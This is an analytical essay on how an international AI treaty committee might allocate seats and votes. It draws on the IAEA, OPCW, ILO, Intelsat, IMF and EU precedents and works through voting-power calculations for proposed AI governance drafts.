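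The Metals Company's move to Washington shows how one large country outside a treaty can give companies an alternative. An AI developer could do the same if the United States or China stayed out, and it would find its product easier to sell, because nodules have to come ashore at a port while a model can reach customers over the internet. Suppliers are a better point of control. The Metals Company depends on Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, a member of the Authority. AI developers similarly depend on chips made with Dutch machines, so a treaty that included the Netherlands could put pressure on developers outside it.

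The Authority's power to suspend work is the most useful part of its law for the running case. The convention lets the Council issue emergency orders, including orders to stop operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. If the Council voted on such an order, three of the four investor states could block it. An AI committee with a similar chamber for the states that host the largest developers would let three of those states block an order to stop a dangerous run. In July 2026 delegates were still debating who should issue emergency orders under the mining code. One wanted the secretary-general to issue them, because the staff can respond at once, while others preferred a faster procedure within the Council.

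## Who should have a seat?

The founders of the Seabed Authority could not agree on a single criterion for a seat, so they divided the seats on its council among five groups. Members of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, have had the same difficulty for seventy years. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces their debate through the agency's archives. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for sharing out seats and concluded that it was futile to look for one decisive factor. In the 1990s an expert group largely agreed on which criteria should count, but not on how to weight them.

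The drafters of an AI treaty would face similar choices. In the running case, governments of countries with large AI developers and governments of countries with badly protected hospitals might read the same test results and vote in opposite ways.

### Six grounds for a seat

Technical capability is the most obvious basis for a seat. States that host frontier developers know the technology best, and a ruling they ignore achieves little. But they may also gain the most from weak rules. South Africa sat on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board for twenty years as the most advanced state in its region. By the time the other members gave that seat to Egypt in 1977, largely because of apartheid, South Africa had begun a secret nuclear weapons programme. The usual reply is that capable states can have seats without a majority, which seems right, since excluding them would not make them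 any safer.

Somebody also has to measure capability. When governments were drafting the nuclear agency's statute in 1956, Egypt argued that countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures that would rank countries differently. China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent, but the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. The Netherlands would rank low on both measures, although the makers of advanced chips depend on Dutch machines.

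Some organisations, including the World Bank and ITER, give more votes to members that pay more. In ITER, an international fusion project, the European Union has 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10, according to Forethought. This makes sense for a lender, because the members that put up the capital lose it if loans fail. But an AI committee would spend mainly on inspectors and testing, which would cost little compared with what a leading developer earns, so a government that wanted lax rules could buy influence cheaply. Making payment a condition of voting would be better. One member of the nuclear Board could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was behind with its contributions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

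Weighting votes by population would correct the oddity that tiny Nauru can have the same vote as India, but it would also make India and China very powerful. Together they have about 35 per cent of the world's population. If decisions needed the support of states with 65 per cent of the population, as many do in the EU, those two could block almost anything with at most one small ally. The EU limits this danger by requiring at least four states to block a decision. Weighting by population also gives governments votes on behalf of citizens who may never have been able to vote them out. Any rule that gives seats to states has this problem, but it is worse when a larger population brings more votes.

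Exposure to harm is the most plainly moral ground for a seat, because people who would suffer from a decision should have a say in it. The model in the running case can break into well-defended networks, so the countries in most danger may be those whose power grids and hospitals run on old software, and few of those countries train frontier models. The Clean Development Mechanism's board had a seat for small island states on similar grounds, since they emit very little but could lose their land. But exposure is hard to measure in advance, and if a model could threaten everyone, exposure gives no basis for choosing fifteen countries out of nearly two hundred. It is therefore better used to reserve a few seats than to fill all of them.

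Diplomats often choose regional balance because it spares them from ranking countries, but the result depends on how the regions are drawn. The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency put Africa and the Middle East in a single region, and some governments thought they had an informal understanding that it would get two elected seats on the Board. It got one in 1957. In 1961 and 1962 the conference elected no African country to the Board. Britain proposed that two African states attend without a vote, and Ghana and Tunisia agreed, although Mayhew records that a few members called this "second-class membership". An amendment guaranteed the region three elected seats from 1963. Some members still belong to none of the agency's regions and so cannot sit on the Board. An AI treaty could prevent such exclusion by assigning every state a region when it joins.

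Finally, the committee could seat experts, since most diplomats can't judge whether a half-trained model is dangerous. Finlay (2026) argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that governments need a shared scientific foundation, and points to the UN's panel of 40 researchers. But knowing what a model can do gives experts no special standing to decide whether the danger justifies stopping a company and perhaps giving up a country's lead. Experts could instead publish a finding before the governments vote, so that any government voting against it would have to explain why.

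### The nuclear agency's Board

The IAEA chooses its Board of Governors by both technical capability and region. Under its statute, the outgoing Board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has none of those ten, the Board also names the most advanced state in that region. In practice, this fills 13 seats. The annual conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms. Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a majority of those voting.

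The Board's hardest votes have concerned Iran, which hid parts of its nuclear programme from inspectors for nearly two decades before 2003.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran has not complied with its safeguards agreement | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the UN Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Iran has not complied | 19 | 3 | 11 |
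| November 2025 | Iran must account for its uranium and admit inspectors | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| September 2026 | Report Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Board elections account for some of the change between the first two votes. Cuba and Syria, which voted no in 2006 along with Venezuela, had joined the Board since September. But seven of the states that abstained in 2005 were still members in February, and five of them (Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen) switched to yes. Iran had given them a reason in January, when it broke the agency's seals and restarted research on enriching uranium.

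Politics also influenced the voting. Days before the vote, the foreign ministers of the Security Council's five permanent members had agreed in London that the Board should report Iran but the Council should wait until March to act. India voted yes both times while it was seeking a nuclear trade deal with the United States, and the American ambassador had said publicly that the deal would die in Congress if India voted otherwise.

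In 2004 the Board learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to nearly weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea was an American ally and a member of the Board, but it had also reported the experiments itself and the quantities were tiny, so a strictly technical body might have made the same decision.

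After the 2006 vote, the Security Council passed resolutions that ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those resolutions, but they came back into force in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The finding of June 2025 concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had been investigating for years. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the finding. (The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, but the resolution the Board passed then was a later one.) Iran then suspended cooperation under a new law because the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring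 nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). These events show that a committee can lose its inspectors when it most needs them, although the timing doesn't show that the vote caused the bombing.

Russia and China helped to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006 but, along with Niger, opposed doing so in 2026. The evidence against Iran had not weakened in those twenty years, so the change in their votes must owe more to their relations with Iran and the West. Since both can veto any action by the Council, the report will probably lead to nothing.

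By contrast, some governments in the middle of the Board changed their votes. The same 35 governments held seats in November 2025 and September 2026, but four more voted yes the second time and four fewer abstained. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into its bombed sites throughout that period may have persuaded them, and so may American pressure during the war with Iran. The vote counts don't show how much each mattered.

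### The chemical weapons council

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has an Executive Council of 41 members, elected by region for two years. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Western Europe and its allies ten, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Within the regions, 16 seats go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industries, judged by published data. The drafters counted industry because factories that make pesticides or plastics can also make ingredients for weapons and would have to admit the inspectors.

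The Council needs 28 votes, two thirds of all its members, to decide a matter of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the conference of all parties, abstentions don't count.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and promised to give up its chemical weapons, but chemical attacks continued. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that had been naming those responsible. In June 2018 the convention's parties voted 82 to 24 at a special conference to give that task to the OPCW's own staff. In April 2020 the staff concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the area of Ltamenah in March 2017.

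In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and nine members abstained. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and to stand for the Council. The parties had never done this to a member before.

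Iran and Russia were fighting on the Syrian government's side, and it is hard to imagine any evidence that would have won their votes. They said the investigators' methods were unsound. Western governments voted in line with the evidence, but they had opposed the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, for years, so their votes are also a weak test of whether the findings mattered. The best sign that they did is that nobody asked the Council to act against Syria over Ltamenah until the staff had named a culprit. Such a thin majority also might not have held without a detailed report.

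Suspension did not make the Assad government cooperate. Progress came after rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new foreign minister went to The Hague in March 2025 and promised the Council that Syria would destroy whatever was left.

Seats meant for states with large chemical industries are not guaranteed. Russia very probably has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe, but in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it lost the election for a Council seat, while Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won. The words "as a rule" allowed this. An AI treaty that promised a seat to the leading AI power in each region would need firmer wording, or its drafters would have to accept that members may vote out a state whose cooperation they need.

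Delegates on both councils vote as their governments instruct. The case for giving seats to advanced states therefore has to rest on keeping powerful states in the treaty, since those seats don't put experts in charge. The knowledge came from the inspectors, which suggests that in the running case the secretariat should test the model, or have someone independent test it, before any government votes.

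### Two countries or many?

MIRI's first draft has a council of fifteen, while its second has only the United States and China. The smaller council is easier to convene, but both members have their own AI developers to protect. If the company in the running case is American and the networks it endangers are in Kenya or Brazil, the smaller council has no member whose only interest is in not being attacked.

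Rivalry between the United States and China would help up to a point, since China would have a strong reason to draw attention to a dangerous American model. It would help less with general rules, because both governments might like limits that kept other countries from catching up while leaving generous exemptions for their own companies. Scher and colleagues expect bargaining strength to count when states negotiate over seats on the council. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the outcome.

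Larger bodies also have drawbacks. In the 1980s, when some members of the nuclear agency wanted a Board of 44, the United States objected that consensus would be harder to reach, consultations would burden the chair more, and members would come to rely on bargaining between blocs. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that more countries would feel responsible for the agency's work and that its decisions would be more transparent. All five stood to gain from a larger Western European share, but they may still have been right. The American objections apply more strongly to an AI committee that might have to meet within a day than to a nuclear Board that usually had months.

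Drafters should expect the number of seats they choose to last. In 1997 the chair of the IAEA's Board proposed abolishing the worldwide "most advanced" category, dividing its seats among the regions and adding four more, according to an IAEA document. That proposal failed, and a Board of 43 that the agency's conference approved two years later has still not taken effect. Two thirds of the members must accept the change, and then 90 per cent of those voting must confirm a list assigning every member to a region. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said the matter was too sensitive for there to be one, while others said there were several.

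When China joined the agency in 1984, members quickly agreed to add a seat for it, but the amendment didn't enter into force until 1990. The leading countries in AI could change more than once in six years. A treaty could avoid this delay by fixing the criteria for seats and having the secretariat recalculate them every few years from published figures, without an amendment.

### States with no frontier developer

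Most countries will never have a company like the one in the running case, but a training cap would make them give up the right to have one, which is a reason to let them vote. Suppliers have an additional claim to a seat. Niger told the nuclear agency in 1977 that it would be "absurd" if regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the Board. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could make a similar argument about AI, as could countries that mine the metals in chips.

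Okolo and Raji describe how rules from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have spread without the participation of most of what they call the Global Majority, meaning economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Developers there have fewer resources. Only 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, against 67 per cent of people worldwide, and by July 2025 only 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies. That number is low partly because of exclusion, but it also means that many governments would join the committee with hardly anyone able to understand a safety evaluation.

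Their evidence supports a voice in AI governance more clearly than a vote on halting a training run. The African Union's AI strategy, which they discuss at length, deals with e-waste, water use, unemployment, misinformation and the loss of local knowledge. A committee with a narrow mandate over dangerous models could do little about these serious problems, and its members might be tempted to widen the mandate to keep support. But a government that has no developer can judge the halt in the running example with fewer conflicts of interest than the one that hosts the company. Money for technical advisers would make that independence more useful.

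*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing the work between two groups. A core group, chosen by criteria such as national AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers, would deal with the most advanced systems. A wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. This split is reasonable for the summits it was designed for, which make no binding rulings. In a treaty committee, countries outside the core would have to obey rules they had no vote on, much as Ghana and Tunisia once attended meetings of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board without a vote.

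The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly at Chinese institutions, also calls for broad membership and recommends a system centred on the United Nations. China would probably have many supporters in such a system. That helps explain why Washington prefers smaller groups, though it is not an argument against the system.

### Taiwan

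Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so it has one of the strongest claims to a seat on grounds of capability. But it has almost no chance of getting one as a state, because China regards it as a province and most governments don't recognise it.

Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan follow the agreement without joining it, and compare this to its position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mistakenly write that Taiwan observes that treaty "without having signed it". The government in Taipei signed it in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the UN. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States.

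The nuclear arrangement has worked for half a century, but it requires less of Taiwan than an AI treaty would. Taiwan has a few nuclear sites and no weapons. The AI agreement would open Taiwan's most valuable industry to inspection by a body that answers to Washington and Beijing, and China could veto any change Taiwan wanted. Taiwan's government would surely see that as a threat to its security as well as its economy.

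Other treaties have given Taiwan a vote by avoiding the word "state". It joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China. It also takes part in decisions, alongside China, as a "fishing entity" in the commission that manages tuna in the western Pacific. An AI treaty could likewise give a seat to any territory that makes more than a certain share of the world's advanced chips.

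China accepted those arrangements when it was keen to join the trade organisation and needed a workable deal on fish. It has since become stricter, and Taiwan has not been able to attend the World Health Organization's annual assembly, even as an observer, since 2016. A right to speak on rules about chips may be the most Taiwan could get. Excluding Taiwan entirely would be risky for the other members, because they can't reliably track new chips without help from the factories that make them.

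### Seats for the developers

Velasco and colleagues would include the leading AI companies in their core group, or make them observers if only countries can be members. They reason that companies build the systems and know the most about them. Two of the paper's many contributors worked at Google DeepMind.

The best precedent for giving companies votes is the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so the votes of a country's employer and worker delegates often cancel out. The governing body has the same proportions, with 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. Ten of the government seats belong to states "of chief industrial importance".

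Employers have some influence over labour conventions, but if everyone votes, they can't block one alone. Adoption takes two thirds of the votes cast, and employers have a quarter of the delegates, so they would also need about a sixth of the government delegates. An adopted convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

Company votes would have much greater effect on an AI committee with binding powers than employers' votes have in the ILO, and it would be hard to find a counterpart to the ILO's worker delegates. Trade unions have members and elections, but nobody has elected a representative for the people whose hospital a model might attack. The ILO's employers come from nearly every country and industry, while a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models. Giving those companies seats would in effect give the two countries extra seats.

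Companies would also have a conflict of interest in every vote. They would all gain from looser general limits, but in a vote on halting one company's training run, its competitors would gain from a halt whether or not the run was dangerous.

Regulated companies know things the regulators don't, and they comply more willingly with rules they helped write. This is the main argument for giving them a vote, but neither point requires one. In the running case, the committee could require the company to hand over its test results, hear its engineers argue against the halt, and then decide without them in the room.

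Employers at the ILO have shown that a minority can block decisions without winning a vote. In 2012, during a dispute over the right to strike, they refused to agree on which countries' labour abuses a conference committee should examine, and it examined none that year. In 2005 a convention on work in fishing received 288 votes in favour and 8 against, but most employers and some governments abstained. Abstentions didn't count towards the quorum of 297, so the convention failed by one vote. The conference adopted a revised text two years later. If an AI committee gave votes to developers, its rules would at least have to count abstentions towards the quorum.

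## How do voting rules share out power?

A committee's voting rule determines how often each government's vote changes the result. When the six founders of the European Economic Community (EEC) voted on proposals from its executive, Luxembourg held one of the 17 votes and could never affect the outcome. Drafters of an AI treaty have to choose how many votes each member gets and how many are needed for a decision, and a small change to either can give a member a veto or leave it unable to affect any result.

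### The cost of a strict rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Group decisions cost members in two ways. External costs are what a member loses when the others outvote it. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to gather enough votes. If a decision takes k votes, the total cost is

C(k) = E(k) + D(k)

External costs, E(k), are the harm that decisions do to outvoted members. They fall as k, the number of votes required, rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because any member can then block a decision. Decision costs, D(k), are the burden of bargaining. They rise with k, and rise steeply near unanimity because the last few members know that the others can't proceed without them. The best rule is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k). On a committee of fifteen, requiring eleven votes instead of ten makes sense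 only if it reduces external costs by more than it raises decision costs.

There may be no single best majority. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2024) shows that Buchanan and Tullock implicitly assumed a convex cost curve, one that falls to a single lowest point and then rises. If the curve has another shape, the best choice may be unanimity or no collective decision at all, or two very different majorities may do equally well. People can use their model to argue about a threshold, but they can't calculate one until someone has estimated the costs.

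*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) applies the same reasoning to states. Suppose a lower training cap is worth $5 billion to each of ten states and costs an eleventh, the home of a leading developer, $30 billion. The cap produces a net gain of $20 billion, but under unanimity the eleventh state will refuse it unless the others pay at least $30 billion in compensation. One of the ten might also hold out for a payment, even though it gains from the cap. If the cap were worth only $2 billion to each of the ten, it would produce a net loss of $10 billion, but a majority would still pass it.

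Unanimity also lets a state protect itself from a committee that deals with dangerous AI while leaving other states exposed to its training runs. If the host government in the running case can refuse a halt, other countries still bear the risk.

The best threshold also depends on the decision. A low threshold suits a halt of a few weeks, because the halt only delays one company and the run continues while members bargain. A higher threshold suits a permanently lower cap, which binds every developer for years and can usually wait for wider agreement. The If Anyone Builds It draft tends toward the reverse, since six votes can be enough for a lasting change to the limits, while a single inspection needs eight.

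According to Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes predict that similar states will accept weaker voting rules, because they have less to fear from one another. States differ sharply over AI, since only a few have frontier developers. On this reasoning, those few will probably insist on a strict rule or extra votes.

Posner and Sykes find every existing system unsatisfactory and suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. Ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one, so a government that feels strongly can cast more votes but must pay heavily for them. They concede that this may be too unusual for organisations to adopt soon. It would also work badly for AI, because a government expecting large profits from its developers could afford many more votes than one worried about its hospitals.

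### What organisations have chosen

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting.

Organisations with more founders were much less likely to choose unanimity. In the statistical model, the chance of choosing it was about even with five founders, about a quarter with fifteen, and close to zero with more than forty. A focus on international security raised the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds were 76 percentage points more likely to weight their votes, and having a major power among the founders raised the probability of weighted voting by eight points. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference.

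A worldwide AI treaty would combine several of these features, which favour different voting rules. It would deal partly with security, which favours unanimity, but its membership would be large, which favours majority voting. It would also need powerful states, which may ask for extra votes. We can't tell from the data which rule would prevail. Blake and Payton also recorded the rule of each organisation's highest body, usually one in which every member sits, so their figures are weak evidence about smaller committees such as the nuclear agency's Board.

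### How to measure the power of a vote

Researchers measure voting power by listing every coalition, meaning every set of members who might support a proposal. With n members there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one. A coalition wins if its members have enough votes to pass the proposal. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's votes.

Coleman, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured how easily a whole body can decide. If w coalitions win, its power to act is

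A = w / 2ⁿ

This is the chance that a proposal would pass if every member tossed a coin to decide its vote.

The Banzhaf index measures the power of one member. Count the coalitions to which member i is critical and call the number cᵢ. The member's share of power is

Bᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The Shapley–Shubik index imagines the members joining a coalition one at a time in random order. The member whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal, and the index is the share of all n! orders in which that happens:

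Sᵢ = (orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) explains that the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over whether a decision passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a fixed prize. A vote to halt a training run has no prize to divide, so the Banzhaf index fits it better. The Shapley–Shubik index might suit a committee that shared out a limited amount of computing power.

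The Mathematics Democracy Institute uses the European Economic Community to show that votes are not the same as power. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

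*Voting in the European Union* counts 14 winning coalitions out of 64, a power to act of about 22 per cent. Each large country was critical to ten of them, Belgium and the Netherlands to six each, and Luxembourg to none. The Banzhaf shares are therefore 23.8 per cent for a large country, 14.3 per cent for Belgium or the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg. Belgium had more power than its 11.8 per cent of the votes would suggest. (On matters that the Commission had not proposed, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, which gave Luxembourg some influence.)

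### The Security Council's veto

The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen for a decision of substance, and its Charter says that these must include the votes of all five permanent members. A winning coalition therefore contains those five and at least four of the ten elected members. The number of ways to choose the elected members is

210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848

The Council's power to act, meaning the share of its 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible coalitions that can pass a decision, is only 2.6 per cent. Coleman found that the original Council was already nearly immobilised and that enlarging it made matters worse. Before 1965 it had eleven members and needed seven votes, so 57 of 2,048 coalitions could win, or 2.8 per cent. The vetoes account for most of the difficulty, since a body of just five members who must all agree would have a power to act of 3.1 per cent.

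A permanent member is critical to all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member is critical only when exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour, which happens in 84 coalitions. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080, so the Banzhaf share is 848/5,080 for each permanent member and 84/5,080 for each elected member. Other indices give very different results.

| Measure | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
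|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% | about 105 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | 16.7% | 1.65% | about 10 to 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Banzhaf, allowing for abstentions | 10.4% | 4.8% | about 2.2 to 1 |

Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* works through the Shapley–Shubik figures. An elected member can be pivotal only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members, and few random orders place all five that early. The Deegan–Packel index considers only the smallest winning coalitions, which here have exactly nine members, and divides the credit equally among the members of each.

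Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, warns that critics of a voting rule can choose an index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters can choose one that makes it look shared. Abe proposes a single measure, the sum of the squared Deegan–Packel shares. The measure is 1 if one member decides everything, 0.067 for fifteen equal members, and only 0.081 for the Security Council. That seems too low for a body in which five governments each hold a veto. Within a coalition, the Deegan–Packel index gives a permanent member no more credit than an elected one, even though the coalition cannot replace a permanent member and can usually replace an elected one.

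The last row of the table comes from *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014), which puts the Council's power to act at 4.0 per cent. This figure reflects the Council's practice since 1946 of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto, despite what the Charter's wording suggests. Part of the increase comes from an assumption Felsenthal and Machover call debatable, that a permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and so votes no a third of the time instead of half. The paper also corrects two earlier miscalculations of the power to act, one by Coleman and one of their own.

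A government that doesn't want to endorse a decision against an ally can let it pass by abstaining. If an AI treaty gives anyone a veto, it should state whether an abstention counts as a veto, because a superpower might tolerate a halt that it would never vote for.

### Majorities and vetoes in the AI drafts

The same method allows a comparison of the councils in MIRI's two drafts, assuming that every member takes part.

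| Rule | Winning coalitions | Power to act | Each member's Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen members, eight votes needed | 16,384 of 32,768 | 50% | 6.7% |
| Fifteen members, ten votes needed | 4,944 of 32,768 | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| Two members, both must agree | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Five members, all must agree | 1 of 32 | 3.1% | 20% |

The council of fifteen has a power to act of 50 per cent on ordinary matters. Every coalition of eight or more leaves a losing group of seven or fewer, so exactly half of all possible coalitions win. The figure falls to 15.1 per cent at ten votes, the number needed for an exemption from the training ban, and would fall to 1.8 per cent at twelve. Hosli and Dörfler found the same non-linear effect in *Why is change so slow?*, a study of the prospects for Security Council reform. Negotiators who settle a dispute by adding two votes to the threshold may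 therefore reduce the council's power to act much more than they intend.

On Coleman's measure of power to act, the council of the United States and China scores 25 per cent, half the score of the council of fifteen. Scher and colleagues expect a small group to adapt faster, and they may still be right, because the measure leaves out how long members take to meet and negotiate. The score depends more on the number of vetoes than on the number of members. A third member with a veto would cut the two-country council's score to 12.5 per cent, and each further member with a veto would halve it again.

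### The equity plan's missing definition

In Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, countries vote according to their equity, and the United States holds 52 per cent. Ordinary matters need a simple majority, so the United States can pass or block any of them alone. Voting theorists call such a member a dictator, and its share of voting power on the Banzhaf index is 100 per cent. Germany or Japan could double its investment without gaining any power over these decisions.

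Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in the main text, six of the nine founders. The United States has a veto because all the other votes total only 48 per cent. To pass a decision, it also needs five of the eight other founders. If later investors always supply any missing votes, 93 of the 512 possible coalitions of founders win, which is a power to act of 18 per cent. The United States' Banzhaf share is 25 per cent and each other founder's is 9.4 per cent. The six-founder requirement therefore gives New Zealand much more influence than its equity would.

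The plan's appendix has no founders' test, so everything there depends on how the organisation counts two thirds of the votes, which the draft leaves open. If only voting shares counted, and companies, which get no votes, bought all 23 per cent of the equity open to later investors, the United States alone would hold 67.5 per cent. Another government could easily prevent this by buying just over one per cent of the total equity, which would bring the American share below two thirds.

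The United States' share of the vote on the first day is a bigger problem, because the plan sells the 23 per cent in stages and unsold shares can't be voted. If the total excludes unsold shares, the United States starts with 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent. The appendix doesn't make clear whether the tenth of the equity reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. If it doesn't, the United States starts with 52/67, or 77.6 per cent.

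Counting every share has almost the opposite effect. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, just over two thirds. Until other countries vote, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision by withholding its support. The founders other than the United States hold nearly 2 per cent each on average, so most or all of them would have a veto. Because the drafters did not define which shares count, the same clause could give the United States sole control or give New Zealand a veto.

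### Intelsat's shrinking majority

Forethought took the idea of voting by equity from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025).

Members voted according to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, and this raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 per cent. New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so the United States would always keep at least 50.5 per cent. (The starting figure was more likely 61 per cent, since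 60.1 per cent reduced by 17 per cent is 49.9.)

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required another 12.5 percentage points on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points together, so the United States needed some European support. But if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for decisions on the budget, contracts, launches and satellites. The three non-European allies could then supply all the extra votes, so European governments could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

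The falling threshold was a clever way to give a minority time to bargain without giving it a permanent veto. An AI treaty could copy it, but for a vote on a halt, the delay would have to be measured in hours, because the company in the running case would have finished its model before the 60 days were up.

The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position for a few years. The United States valued early control more, because the first decisions would settle which kind of satellite the system used. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, no matter how much the country used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed Intelsat, gave up that role by 1979.

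The new rules also limited the power that came with 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three board members, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three allies on the board to defeat a proposal that all the other members supported. Members privatised the organisation in 2001, under pressure from competitors.

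The AGI plan copies the promise to renegotiate. Its treaty is also interim, and members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The Europeans of 1964 could expect their bargaining position to improve, but if AGI gave the United States a large and growing lead, its partners would be in a weaker position when the talks began. The United States would also have already held its majority through the years that mattered most. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is increasing. A partner that wanted a smaller American share would do better to get the reduction and its date written into the first treaty.

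### The IMF, the EU and square roots

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes mainly by the size of each member's economy. Amendments and changes to members' shares need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States, with around 17 per cent, is the only country that can block them alone. A high threshold can turn a modest share of the votes into a veto. If an AI treaty weighted votes by economic output and copied the 85 per cent rule, the United States and China would each have a veto.

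Power indices can mislead in a body with one large member and many small ones. If the large member has a share w of the votes, there are very many small members and a decision needs half the votes, the large member's Shapley–Shubik index approaches w/(1 − w), which is 20.5 per cent for a 17 per cent share. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research showing that the index tends to understate the largest member's influence in real bodies of this sort, and advises against using it for them.

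The EU's double majority counts both governments, which helps small countries, and population, which helps large ones. At least four governments must oppose a proposal to block it, so any 24 of the 27 can pass one whatever their populations. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) treats the rule as a combination of three weighted votes.

An AI treaty could use the same structure with computing power in place of population. A proposal might need the support of a majority of states that together have at least 65 per cent of the world's data centres. The United States has almost half of those data centres, so it would have a veto unless blocking a decision also required several states.

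In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose examined how a delegate's voting power should depend on their country's population. Suppose each delegate votes as the majority at home wishes. In a country of N voters who decide independently, the chance that one voter decides the national result is about √(2/(πN)). This chance falls with the square root of the population, so a delegate's power should rise with the square root to give people in every country equal influence. India has roughly 80 times as many people as the Netherlands, so its delegate would get about nine times the power.

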